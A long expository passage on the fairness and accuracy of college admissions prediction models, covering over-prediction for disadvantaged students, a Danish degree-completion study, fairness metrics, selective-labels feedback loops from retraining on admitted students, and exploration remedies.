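The first two columns also have the same pattern as the national data, with more false negatives in one group and more false positives in the other. So the error rates in Gándara and colleagues' study show which students the model's mistakes would harm if a college used it for admission, but they do not show that Black and Hispanic students' scores were too low.

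### Do common formulas overrate disadvantaged students?

Researchers who study admissions tests have asked a version of this question for decades. They fit one formula to all students, usually to predict first-year college grades from test scores and high school grades. Then they subtract each group's predicted average from its actual average. A negative result means the formula over-predicted that group's average.

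*Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) compares predicted and actual college grades for more than 223,000 students at 171 four-year colleges. The formula over-predicted the grades of underrepresented minority students, men, and students whose parents had less education, and slightly under-predicted women's grades. Parental education is an imperfect but fairly close proxy for income. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper, going back to the 1970s, mostly found the same pattern for race and sex. Adding test scores to a formula that used only high school grades usually reduced over-prediction for Black and Hispanic students.

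The effect may be small. In a 1996 report, the testing organization ACT found that predictions of grades in individual courses were slightly too high for Black students and for men, but judged the differences minor in practice.

The College Board and ACT sell admissions tests, so they have an interest in these results. But Bird and colleagues had no test to sell, and their models erred in the same direction. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that prediction models underrate disadvantaged students. On average, a single formula for all students seems to predict slightly better grades and graduation rates for disadvantaged students than they go on to achieve.

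Less of the evidence uses family income directly. In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, Edgar Sanchez (2025) studied 4,711 students at ten public colleges in a southern state, including 1,097 from families with incomes below $36,000. His models predicted whether a student would average at least a C in the first year. He concluded that ordinary logistic regression, particularly with ACT scores, tended to treat groups more evenly than a machine-learning model designed for fairness. He also warned that relying on either test scores or high school grades alone could introduce bias, especially for African American and low-income students.

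Sanchez's standard for even treatment was loose, however. He borrowed the four-fifths rule and accepted any ratio between two groups' rates from 0.8 to 1.25. A model that correctly identifies 95% of successful higher-income students and 77% of successful low-income students would pass with a ratio of 0.81, although it misses 23% of the successful low-income students and only 5% of the successful higher-income students. He also had to leave out a quarter of the original students because they had not reported their family's income.

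Over-prediction can arise without anyone treating the groups differently, because test scores and grades are imperfect measures. Suppose a score equals a student's real preparation, in grade points, plus random noise, and college grades depend only on preparation. Let r be the share of the variation in scores that comes from preparation. A formula fitted to everyone will then over-predict a group's average grade by

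(1 − r) × (average preparation of all students − average preparation of the group)

If r is 0.8 and the group is half a grade point below the overall average, the formula over-predicts by 0.1. Because the data are noisy, the formula pulls each prediction toward the overall average, which is too high for a group that is less prepared on average. Marini and colleagues list several possible explanations for over-prediction, including measurement error, the quality of earlier schooling, differences in students' experience of college, and stricter grading in some courses than in others.

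These studies also have the selective labels problem, since they include only people who enrolled. Inside Higher Ed reported that a critic named Schaeffer raised this objection to a study of the SAT and low-income students. He argued that no one can judge the test's effect on low-income students from only those who take it and enroll, because test requirements deter many others from applying. The missing students could have done better or worse than the formula predicts. If colleges admitted low-income applicants with modest scores only when they had impressive essays, those who enrolled would probably do better than rejected low-income applicants with similar scores.

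### Prior advantage in the label, the inputs and the sample

Critics can accept that formulas over-predict and still object to judging predictions by college grades and degrees, which depend partly on money and support. A low graduation rate among poorer students may reflect the college as much as the students. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning models based on 168,550 student records from one college, describes its own success label as "an institutional artifact, not a neutral fact about students". The college had run support programs but had no record of which students they had helped, so some students may have succeeded because of help that the data do not show.

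Money affects the label in the same way. Suppose 70% of low-income students with a certain school record would graduate if the college covered their costs, but only 60% graduate without that aid because some run out of money. A score of 0.7 is then too high at a college that offers no aid and correct at one that covers their costs. The 60% figure is an accurate forecast if nothing changes, but it doesn't show whether the college should reject these students or spend more on aid.

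Prior advantage also affects what a model's inputs mean. Kleinberg and colleagues compare two applicants who both score 1,100 on the SAT, one from New Trier, a Chicago suburb with excellent public schools and a median family income of $145,000, and the other from Englewood, a Chicago neighborhood where the median is under $20,000. They argue that the second applicant almost certainly worked harder for the same score, and that a model with no information about background has to treat the two as equal. The argument is persuasive about effort but less so as a forecast, because the over-prediction studies suggest that disadvantaged students on average get lower college grades than others with the same scores. Later obstacles or weaker schooling seem to outweigh any extra determination in the first year.

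A third possible source of bias is the sample, since fewer disadvantaged students attend college and a model has fewer of them to learn from. In the national data, error rates for Black and Hispanic students varied much more across random splits than those for white students, so they depended more on which students happened to be in the training data. But Bird and colleagues found little sign that low numbers caused the bias in Virginia. When they reduced the number of non-Black students in the training data to match the number of Black students, the bias in the course model stayed about the same. The bias was more than twice as large for first-time students as for returning ones, whose records included earlier college grades. Black students were more likely to be in their first term, so the models often had less information about them. In Virginia, the amount of information about each student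 seems to have mattered more than the number of students.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a formula that separates these effects. Let D stand for the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's average. Then

D(score) = D(true) + [D(label) − D(true)] + [D(best) − D(label)] + [D(score) − D(best)]

Here "true" is the performance the college cares about, "label" is the outcome it records, "best" is the best possible prediction of that label from the available inputs, and "score" is what the model learned from its sample. The equation always holds because everything on the right cancels except D(score). It divides the gap in scores into a real difference in performance and the parts that come from the label, the inputs and the training.

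With invented numbers, the dispute over over-prediction becomes easier to follow:

0.15 = 0.10 + 0.08 − 0.04 + 0.01

The recorded graduation rates of the two groups are 18 percentage points apart (0.10 + 0.08), while their average scores are 15 points apart. Judged by recorded graduation, the model scores the disadvantaged group too high relative to the other group. But if graduation did not depend on money, the real difference would be 10 points, and by that standard the model scores the disadvantaged group too low. Researchers can estimate every quantity here except the real difference, so the data alone do not settle which standard a college should use.

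### Can richer inputs help?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that more information can help disadvantaged applicants. In one of their examples, a model that uses only an applicant's high school has to give everyone from a poor school the same low score. Adding grades lets the model identify the students who did well there.

Suppose 100 people apply from a school where 30 of the applicants would graduate from college. With no other information, each gets a score of 0.3, and a college with a threshold of 0.5 rejects them all. If grades separate them into 25 applicants with a score of 0.8 and 75 with a score of about 0.13, the college admits the 25, and 20 of them graduate. The average score is still 0.3, but the college now admits two-thirds of the applicants who would graduate. By contrast, at a rich school where everyone would otherwise score 0.7, grades would push some applicants below the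 threshold. Better information therefore tends to help groups whose average score is below the threshold, as it often is for low-income applicants at a selective college.

The researchers used real data to test a related argument about race instead of income. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by some of the same people, reports that including race in an admissions model can improve both fairness and accuracy. The 2019 article gives the details. The researchers used a national survey of students who were in eighth grade in 1988, and compared 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended four-year colleges. They simulated admitting a class in which 14% of students would have college grade averages below 2.75. Without race among the inputs, 7% of that class would be Black. With race included, the share could rise to 19%. Adjusting the inputs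 until both groups had the same averages produced a share of 11%.

The model with race did better because high school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. The model without race ranked some Black students among the most likely to get low grades when they were in fact among the least likely, so it rejected strong Black applicants and admitted weaker ones in their place.

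However, knowing an applicant's race would not have produced the 19% on its own, because the simulated college also ranked Black and white applicants separately and chose how far down each list to go. This fits the 2018 paper's main argument, that a college should train the most accurate model it can and then pursue fairness in how it uses the scores, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. American colleges can no longer set different thresholds by race, and the simulation did not test setting them by income. The result also depends on only 469 Black students, all of whom had already got into a college.

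When Bird and colleagues added race to the course model in their Virginia study, the bias fell and overall accuracy stayed the same. This happened because predictions for Black students dropped relative to those for white students with the same record. In an admissions model with one threshold for everyone, that change could lead to more rejections of Black applicants. Adding race to the degree model slightly increased the bias, so including race may not reduce bias even when the same team uses similar data.

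An income field could have the same effect. If a single formula for all students over-predicts low-income students' results, a graduation model that uses income will probably score them lower. In the previous section's models of past admission decisions, by contrast, background information helped low-income applicants because readers had used it in their favor. Information about what an individual student has done is more promising than a group label. For example, *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* reports a trial of course placement in which algorithms that predicted results better than the usual tests put many more students into college-level courses without reducing pass rates.

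Bird and colleagues suggest adding high school transcripts and surveys of new students, and an admissions office could collect similar information from applicants. It could not collect the earlier college grades that seem to have made the Virginia models fairer to returning students, because those grades exist only for people a college has already admitted.

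## Predicting degree completion in Denmark

*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) uses national admissions records from Denmark to compare models for predicting degree completion with the country's existing ways of ranking applicants. The main models use only school grades and the degree program a student would enter, whereas several of the models in the previous section used college grades. The paper also compares results for students from more and less advantaged families, which the American studies of race did not do.

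### Two quotas and one label

Danish applicants can list up to eight programs in order of preference, each at a particular institution, such as economics at the University of Copenhagen. Most programs fill their places through two quotas. Quota 1 ranks all applicants by high school grade average. Applicants can also choose to be considered in Quota 2, where program staff rank them on other evidence, such as essays, CVs or admission tests. A central system then offers each applicant a place in the first program on their list for which they rank high enough.

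Family background affects degree completion a good deal in Denmark, even though universities charge no tuition and students can live on state grants and loans. According to Research Professional News' *University success in Denmark is down to social class more than money*, a study of 200,000 students put the risk of not finishing at 31% for those from non-academic homes and 15% for those whose parents had completed higher education. Family money should affect completion less in Denmark than in the United States, but prior advantage still affects the outcome label.

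Nielsen and colleagues trained models to predict whether students would complete the program that admitted them. They used 376,802 students who entered from 2006 to 2016 for training and 47,404 who entered in 2017 for testing. Of the 2017 group, 68% completed their program. Testing on a later year imitates real use fairly well, since a college applies its model to people who arrive after the training data ends.

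This label counts students who switch programs and graduate in another subject as failures, and such switching is common in Denmark. *College Admission as a Screening and Sorting Device* (Gandil and Leuven, 2022) finds that, among marginal applicants in the same admissions system, about 50% of those admitted on grades complete the program, while 81% complete some degree. So roughly three in five of the marginal entrants whom this label would record as failures complete a different degree.

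### How well the models rank students

Nielsen and colleagues compare rankings by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen student who completed their degree above a randomly chosen one who did not. Random ranking would score 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

| Information and method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Grade average and program | up to 64.6% |
| Detailed grades and program, LSTM | 67.4% |
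| Detailed grades and program, logistic regression | 68.5% |
| Detailed grades and program, gradient-boosted trees | 68.5% |
| Detailed grades and program, transformer | 69.6% |

Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The LSTM and the transformer are neural networks that process a student's grades in order, as a language model processes words. Most of the improvement, whichever model was used, came from replacing a single grade average with detailed grades from middle and high school. The transformer scored only 1.1 percentage points higher than logistic regression, and it still ranked about three in ten pairs of students in the wrong order.

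Adding the parents' income, wealth and education, together with the student's age, sex, origin and schools, made little difference. Logistic regression stayed at 68.5%, and the transformer fell to 68.9%. Family background may still affect completion, but grades and choice of program probably already act as proxies for it.

### A simulated cut of one place in ten

Denmark recently decided to reduce university intake by about 10%, and the researchers simulated this cut on students who had entered in 2017. Within each program, they removed the lowest-ranked tenth, first using the existing rankings and then using each model's. All of these students had enrolled, so the researchers could check in the records who finished. The better method removes fewer eventual graduates.

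| Who chooses the students to drop | Students dropped | Of these, completed the program | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rankings | 4,025 | 2,281 | 56.7% |
| Logistic regression | 4,025 | 1,904 | 47.3% |
| Transformer | 4,025 | 1,768 | 43.9% |

Logistic regression would have kept 377 more graduates than the current rankings, and the transformer 513 more. But nearly half of the students whom logistic regression would have dropped, 1,904 in all, completed the program and would therefore have been false negatives. Among the roughly 43,000 remaining students, the completion rate would have been less than one percentage point higher than under the current rankings. The models' advantage also became unclear once the simulated cut exceeded about a fifth of students.

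The models were also better than human assessors at identifying students who would not complete. When 555 students were dropped from quota 2, 64.5% of those dropped under the staff's ranking had completed, compared with 58% of those dropped under logistic regression, even though the model did not use essays or CVs. But quota 2 may also influence who applies, which this comparison does not measure. Its entrants had lower school grades than quota 1 entrants, yet 74% of them completed, against 67%. Gandil and Leuven attribute most of the benefit of alternative assessment to who applies, because the extra work discourages people less suited to the program. If universities replaced the assessors with a model and stopped asking for essays, they might lose that benefit.

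Nielsen and colleagues estimate that even logistic regression would raise government revenue by $86 million for each year's intake. They multiply the 377 additional graduates by about $230,000 each in extra income and consumption taxes, using the lowest available Danish estimate of what a degree adds to earnings. They put the costs at $1 million initially and $16.6 million a year to run. Nearly all of the running cost is an allowance for people overriding good predictions. They take the override rate, 18%, from a study of American bail judges and call that figure very uncertain.

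The estimated benefit looks too high because it compares a graduate with someone who has no higher education, which assumes that a student turned away from one program would never earn a degree elsewhere. Since many marginal entrants who leave a program finish another, many of the rejected students would probably graduate too. The models may well save money, but $86 million is closer to an upper limit than to the conservative figure the researchers intended.

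### Even rankings and uneven errors

To compare students by family background, the researchers combined both parents' income, wealth and years of education into one index and split students at the median. Their main measure of fairness is ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves. A ROC curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of eventual graduates who would pass it against the share of non-graduates who would pass it. In symbols,

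ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt

where A and B are the two groups and t runs along the share of non-graduates who pass. The result is 0 if a method separates graduates from non-graduates equally well in both groups. By this measure, most of the models were about as even as the current rankings, and the LSTM was somewhat more even.

That is weaker reassurance than it seems, because ABROCA depends only on the order of students within each group. If a model subtracted 0.2 from the score of every student from a less advantaged family, the order within that group would not change, so neither would its ROC curve or the ABROCA. But many more of those students would fall below a common threshold. A method can therefore do well on this measure and still have a large disparate impact.

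Small samples also inflate ABROCA. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups for which a model was equally accurate. The median ABROCA should have been zero, but it was 0.08 with 100 students in the test data and 0.03 with 1,000, because chance differences between the curves can only add to the area. The Danish researchers had to calculate ABROCA separately for each program and take an average weighted by program size. The 2017 data cover 842 programs with an average of about 56 students each. Much of the unevenness they measured in both the models and the current rules may be noise that hides a real difference between the two.

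*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) found that a test with 1,000 students reliably detects a gap between groups only if their AUCs differ by at least 10 percentage points. For comparison, the transformer's AUC was 5 points higher than that from ranking by grade average.

The researchers also compared the models' scores directly. This does not require splitting students by program, so the samples are large and the results more informative. Among students with similar scores, completion did not differ significantly between groups, so the models appear to be calibrated. This differs from the American pattern of over-prediction for disadvantaged students. But average scores and error rates did differ for nearly every model and group, generally to the detriment of historically disadvantaged groups. Sex was the exception, since the errors went against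 men. The calibration example in the first section showed the same combination, where accurate scores led to more false negatives among low-income applicants.

The current rankings produce no predicted probabilities, so the researchers could not run these tests on them. They also do not report how many of the 4,025 dropped students came from less advantaged families under each method. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that admission by model would not make unfairness worse than it is now. Their evidence supports this for the accuracy of rankings, subject to the problem of small programs. It does not support it for rejection rates, because the results would look much the same whether a model rejected more low-income students than the grade average does or fewer.

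### Testing a cut and testing an expansion

The researchers say that their comparison avoids the selective labels problem. They are right about the cut, because every student whom either method would drop had enrolled, and the central records give the exact order in which the current rules had ranked them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced this approach as "contraction", with bail as one application. It works because the new policy accepts only people whom the old one had accepted.

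Any policy that accepts someone new requires different evidence.

| Change in admissions | Outcomes needed for the test | Available in the Danish records? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a tenth of those admitted | Completion among admitted students | Yes |
| Rank all applicants again for the same number of places | Completion among admitted students and those who would replace them | Only for students already admitted |
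| Add places | Completion among applicants rejected so far | No |

The simulated cut is also an unusual use of a model, because universities would first admit students by the current rules and then use the model to remove some of them. A university that adopted a model would more likely use it to rank all its applicants, and some whom it now rejects would move above some whom it now admits. A low-income applicant with a modest average but strong grades in the relevant subjects might be among those who move up. The simulation covers only admitted students, so it cannot show which rejected applicants would have succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say how the models would perform for people who did not get in.

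Gandil and Leuven's findings are a reason to be careful about filling in missing outcomes by assuming that rejected applicants would do as well as admitted students with similar grades. They compared applicants just above and just below the admission cutoffs, and found that the grade average predicts completion better for marginal applicants than the usual analysis of admitted students suggests, but that the rankings made by quota 2 assessors predicted little.

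Comparing students on either side of an admissions cutoff can also reveal benefits that a completion label leaves out. *The Major Divide* (Razavi, 2026) found that Danish students from low-income families who scored just above the cutoff for a more selective program earned 9% more at age 30 than those just below it, while students from high-income families had no detectable gain. Yet *Essays on the Sources of Intergenerational Mobility* (Razavi Ebrahimi, 2025), the same economist's dissertation, found that clearing the cutoff made no difference to whether students completed college. A model trained on completion would therefore have no basis for favoring the low-income applicant for that place, even though that applicant would benefit more from it.

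These results apply to people close to a cutoff, where, according to the dissertation, low-income students have better grades than low-income students in general. The results do not show what would happen if universities admitted applicants far below the cutoff, but they are evidence about people whom a simulated cut leaves out entirely.

### What the cut would remove from later records

The simulation was possible only because Denmark had not yet carried out the cut. If universities had used logistic regression to decide which 2017 entrants to reject, the records would not show how the 4,025 rejected students would have done in those programs, including the 1,904 who actually completed them. Less advantaged students would probably be overrepresented among the rejected, since their scores are lower on average. Nobody could repeat the comparison for that year or check whether the model's lowest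 scores were right. National registers would show only whether the rejected students graduated elsewhere.

A simple grade limit has the same effect. The University Post reported that the University of Southern Denmark planned to raise its minimum average for quota 1 to 7, on the Danish scale that runs up to 12, because its rector thought it had admitted too many students who were unable to finish. Once the limit is in force, the university will admit no new students below 7 through quota 1. It won't learn whether those students would have finished, so it will find it harder to tell whether it set the limit too high.

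Quota 2 provides some of the missing data, since it admits people whom quota 1 would reject. The average grade of its 2017 entrants was 5.8, compared with 7.6 in quota 1. It resembles exploration, except that applicants select themselves and staff then choose among them. However, it may be least informative about low-income students. *Test-Based Admission to Selective Universities* (2016) found that this route did not favor first-generation students and gave low-achieving children of professional families a way in. If one model ranked applicants in both quotas, quota 2 would provide less evidence that could contradict the model's predictions.

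### Obstacles to using the models

The most accurate model in the study, a transformer, also used the programs each applicant had listed and their order, which raised its AUC to 70.5%. That information partly reflects ambition and self-knowledge, but applicants can easily change it. Danish admissions deliberately exclude it so that applicants have no reason to misstate their preferences. Nielsen and colleagues warn that even a model limited to grades could lead pupils to choose school courses for their expected effect on the score. Replacing public grade cutoffs with predicted scores would also make it harder for applicants to judge which programs they could get into.

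Lack of transparency is a stronger objection to the transformer than to logistic regression, whose weights anyone can inspect. Different methods for explaining a transformer's predictions can give conflicting explanations, which may not reflect how the model made those predictions. Transparency matters because the European Union's AI Act treats admissions models as high-risk and requires human oversight. Oversight is awkward in any ranking, because an official who moves one applicant up may push another out. The transformer would keep 136 more graduates than logistic regression, which the researchers estimate is worth $31 million a year. However, they doubt it could meet the legal requirements.

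They also want further checks on new cohorts, other programs and rejected applicants before any university uses such a model. The main results come from a single year's intake, and few countries have school and university records as complete as Denmark's. Denmark still allocates quota 1 places by grade average, according to the Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science's *letter of rejection 2025* (2025).

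## What happens when a model is retrained only on the students it admitted

Suppose applicants from a group of poorly funded schools succeed at a college 65% of the time, and the college admits anyone whose estimated chance of success is at least 60%. It should admit these applicants. But it has seen only 20 students from those schools, and 11 of them succeeded. It therefore estimates their chance at 55% and rejects everyone from those schools from then on.

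The college has made an ordinary sampling error. On average, 13 of 20 such students would succeed, and 12 would have met the threshold. The chance that 11 or fewer succeed is about 24%, so a college that judged many such groups by samples of 20 students would wrongly reject about a quarter of the groups.

### Why the error lasts

When the college retrains the model a year later, it has the same 20 students and the same 11 successes, so its estimate is still 55%. It will still be 55% after ten years, no matter how many people from those schools apply. Even if the schools improve and 80% of their applicants would now succeed, the college's records will not change, because none of those applicants enrols.

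Yearly retraining preserves underestimates, but it tends to correct overestimates. Suppose applicants from some other schools succeed only 55% of the time, but 13 of the first 20 admitted succeed. The college estimates their chance at 65% and admits 30 more, of whom 16 or 17 succeed. The estimate drops to about 59%, and the college stops admitting applicants from those schools.

A group that passes the first check can still be dropped later. Suppose the college admits ten more students from a group that passed, then checks again. The chance that it has by then dropped a group with a true rate of 65% rises from 24% to about 30%. Each later check could also drop the group for good, though the risk at each check shrinks as the records grow.

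*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) calls this "perpetual underestimation" and studies it in hiring. The term describes cases where employers hire nobody from a group after an initial sampling phase. In the paper's model, the groups are equally skilled, and the minority is passed over only because employers have too few past cases to judge it by.

The college has little reason to notice. If it turns away 50 of these applicants a year and admits marginal applicants with a 60% chance of graduating instead, it will have only two or three fewer graduates, even though 50 people lost a place.

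### Ten places a year

Now suppose the college explores by admitting ten applicants a year from those schools despite its estimate. The table shows what it would find on average.

| Years of exploration | Students seen | Successes, on average | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 1 | 30 | 17.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 5 | 70 | 43.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 120 | 76 | 63% |

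The average estimate reaches the threshold after two years, but more bad luck could keep a particular college's estimate low. After ten years, there is still about a 17% chance that it is below 60%.

The number of graduates the college gains or loses through exploration depends on who would otherwise have had the 100 places. If they were marginal applicants with a 60% chance of graduating, 60 of them would have graduated, compared with 65 of the students admitted through exploration. The college therefore gained five graduates, although its estimate of 55% had led it to expect to lose five. If the true rate were 40%, ten years of exploration would leave it with 20 fewer graduates, but the estimate would average 46% after three years and the college could stop then.

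The college's total leaves out the harm to students. Of the 100 students the college admits through exploration, about 35 do not succeed, and some of them will leave with debt and no degree.

### Repeated retraining and stable models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the standard mathematical account of retraining when a model affects its own data. Let θ stand for the weights in a model, and D(θ) for the applicants and outcomes that result from using it. In repeated risk minimization, each new model is the one that fits best on the data produced under the last one:

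θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Z is one person's inputs and outcome, ℓ is the loss (how wrong the prediction was), and E is the average. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε limits how much the data change when the model changes, β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its lowest point. Roughly, retraining settles if the population reacts only mildly to the model, but may never settle if the reaction is too strong.

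A stable model can still do harm, as we can see by adapting the paper's biased coin example to a college. Suppose 70% of students from rich schools and 30% of students from poor schools would succeed without any model. The college then gives more support to students with high predictions and less to students with low ones. This raises or lowers each group's success rate by a fifth of the distance between its prediction and 50%. A model that predicts 70% and 30% therefore produces rates of 74% and 26%. Retraining on those rates produces 74.8% and 25.2%, and further retraining settles at 75% and 25%. The final model is perfectly calibrated, but its use has widened the gap between the groups from 40 points to 50.

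The performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data it produces, would be worse for the poor schools. It would predict 83% and 17% and produce rates of 77% and 23%, because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, not to the students' welfare. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a stable model is much easier to recognize than an optimal one. A college can test for stability by retraining once, but to find the optimal model it would have to know how students respond to every model it might use.

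In the coin example, the model changes how students do, while in the example of the 20 students it changes only which outcomes the college can record. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls a change in people's results an "outcome feedback loop" and a change in the records an "ML model feedback loop". The theory of repeated risk minimization usually assumes that every applicant has a recorded outcome, so it leaves out the second kind of loop.

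### A population in which everyone would succeed

In October 2026 Valdrighi and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that retraining on accepted people can fail completely even if the population never reacts to the model. In admissions terms, their counterexample has 90% of applicants coming from poor schools (x = −1) and 10% from rich schools (x = 1), and every applicant would succeed.

The model predicts success with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where x is 1 for applicants from rich schools and −1 for applicants from poor schools, and the weight θ can be anything from 0 to some maximum B. The college admits anyone with a prediction of at least 50%. If it had everyone's outcomes, the best θ would be 0, which gives every applicant exactly 50% and admits them all. With any θ above 0, the college admits only the applicants from rich schools and rejects the other nine-tenths. Everyone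 it admits succeeds, so its records contain no mistakes, and the loss on them keeps falling as θ rises. Retraining therefore pushes θ to B. If B is 5, the model now predicts a 99.3% chance of success for applicants from rich schools and 0.7% for those from poor schools.

Unlike in the example of the 20 students, this result does not depend on luck, and more data would not change it. Because one weight has to serve both kinds of school, the model can raise its scores for students from rich schools only by lowering its scores for students from poor ones. Adding a second weight that raised everyone's score would let the model predict success for both groups, if it had complete data. Data from rich schools alone would not be enough to separate the effects of the two weights. The example shows how bad retraining can get, and a real model with many inputs would usually do better.

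*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives a more realistic example, based on American credit scores. A new bank wants at least 70% of its loans repaid. It does not know how repayment depends on the score, so it first lends only to applicants above a cautious cutoff, then fits a model to the results. When the first cutoff was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model led to practically useless lending decisions, even though it learned from 10,000 sampled scores. The strictest cutoffs also produced rules that accepted Black and white applicants at equal rates, so comparing acceptance rates would not have revealed the problem. More lenient first cutoffs could lead to nearly the best possible decisions.

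The same paper proves that a rule that starts out too strict will never become correct if each update accepts only people the previous rule would have accepted. Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on its training data, so they meet this condition once the rule makes none. Few college models will reach that point, because nobody can predict graduation perfectly, even among admitted students. The proof applies to them less directly than the lending example does.

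### Why an audit of admitted students can miss the harm

A fairness audit can miss such an error if it covers only admitted students. One common standard, equal opportunity, requires that applicants who would succeed have the same chance of admission whichever group they belong to. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a May 2026 paper by the same three researchers as the October one, proves that an audit limited to accepted people always finds a gap of zero on this standard. Everyone in the audit was admitted, so the admission rate among those who succeed is 100% in every group.

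The invented college in the first section shows how large an error this can hide. Suppose again that half of its rejected low-income applicants would have graduated, but its model predicts that only 30% would.

| Whose outcomes the audit uses | Higher-income graduates admitted | Low-income graduates admitted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted students only | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Everyone, with the model's predictions for rejected applicants | 64% | 40% | 24 points |
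| Everyone, with true outcomes | 64% | 29% | 35 points |

The percentages are shares of all those who graduate or would have graduated. Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions finds most of the gap here but understates it, because the model that wrongly rejected these applicants also predicts their outcomes. The paper shows that the distortion for each group depends on the group's rejection rate and the average prediction error for its rejected members. Both may well be higher for low-income applicants.

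The paper examines two other standards, one comparing groups by success rate and the other by the share of correct decisions. Under either standard, groups can show no gap among accepted people and still have a gap overall. A model retrained to pass an audit of accepted people might do so by accepting people with similar success rates from each group, while still rejecting many more good candidates from one group than from the other.

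### Assuming the worst about missing outcomes

If a college can't see what would have happened to the applicants it rejected, it can at least put limits on it. Valdrighi and colleagues build their remedy on this idea. For each rejected applicant, the method needs a lowest and a highest plausible chance of success, l and u. It then trains the next model on real outcomes for accepted people and on a worst-case loss for rejected ones:

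worst-case loss = ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant would fail, and Δ is how much larger the loss would be if the applicant would succeed. The result is never smaller than the average loss for any chance between l and u. "Worst case" refers to the size of the error, so the method doesn't assume that rejected applicants would fail. With limits of 0 and 1, which are always safe, it pulls their predictions toward 50%, and narrower limits pull them toward a value between the two.

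The method narrows the limits by assuming that similar people have similar chances of success. Suppose students with a given record succeed 70% of the time, and that this chance changes by at most 5 percentage points for each step of difference between two records. A rejected applicant two steps away must then have a chance between 60% and 80%. The method compares each rejected applicant with everyone past models accepted and keeps the narrowest limits it finds.

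For a logistic model, the distance between the weights this method chooses in one round and those that complete data would give is at most

(R/γ) × average of (1 − O)(u − l)

R is the maximum size of an applicant's inputs, γ is the curvature from before, and O is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the college rejects fewer people or has narrower limits for those it rejects. Errors accumulate over many rounds, but if retraining on complete data would converge, the distance from the stable model stays below κ/(1 − η), where κ is the largest possible error in one round and η is εβ/γ. The researchers have not proved that their method settles on a single model.

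The method was tested in simulated lending, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Each applicant had a credit score and a race, both drawn from American data, and the scores rose or fell in response to the model's decisions. Over time, the average gap between the lower and upper limits for rejected applicants narrowed to 8 percentage points, with limits of about 16% and 24%. The method predicted about as well as a model trained on everyone's outcomes, and came closer to that model's weights than any alternative. Training on several past rounds of accepted applicants was hardly better than training on the latest round alone. This suggests that a college that kept longer records of admitted students would do little to make up for the missing records of students it didn't admit.

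This was a fairly easy test. Most rejected borrowers would not have repaid, so there were few good borrowers to miss. Only two inputs varied, credit score and race, whereas a college application can have well over a hundred, which makes it hard to define which applicants are similar.

The main obstacle is that the method relies on an assumed rate at which chances change between similar people. The researchers gave it the true rate, 0.15, and it still worked well when they made this figure 50% too high or too low. But a college could not learn the rate from its records of accepted people, because they don't show how quickly chances fall among the rejected. It could estimate the rate by accepting some people at random. With 200 random acceptances, a cautious estimate was 0.46, three times the true rate, and with 2,000 it was still 0.29. Predictions made using 0.29 were only slightly worse,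 but few colleges could admit 2,000 students at random. The worst-case method therefore reduces the need for exploration, but a college would still need some unless experts could supply a safe limit for the rate.

### Exploration

Kilbertus and colleagues show that a college could learn the best rule if it gave every kind of applicant some chance of admission, even a small one. For example, it could admit everyone above the threshold and either a small random share of those below it or every tenth one. It would then correct for the small share by weighting each admitted student by the inverse of their chance of admission. If it admits 10 of 100 applicants from poor schools and 7 succeed, it counts them as 100 applicants with 70 successes. The smaller the share, the more one lucky or unlucky student affects the estimate.

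Random selection uses places inefficiently because it gives as many to applicants from groups the college already knows well as to those from groups it knows little about. The college could instead add a bonus for uncertainty. In the example of the 20 students, the estimate of 55% has a standard error of about 11 points. If the college adds one standard error, the group scores 66% and gets in. A group with an estimate of 58% based on 1,000 students would get a bonus of less than 2 points and stay below the 60% cutoff. As the college admits more students from the poor schools, their bonus shrinks, so the college will stop admitting them if they do badly.

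*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested this approach on job applications to a large American company. It studied race instead of income, and interviews instead of college places. An ordinary model chose the applicants most likely to get and accept a job offer if interviewed, while an exploring model also gave a bonus to applicants whose chances were more uncertain. Both models were retrained on the results for the applicants they chose.

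| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

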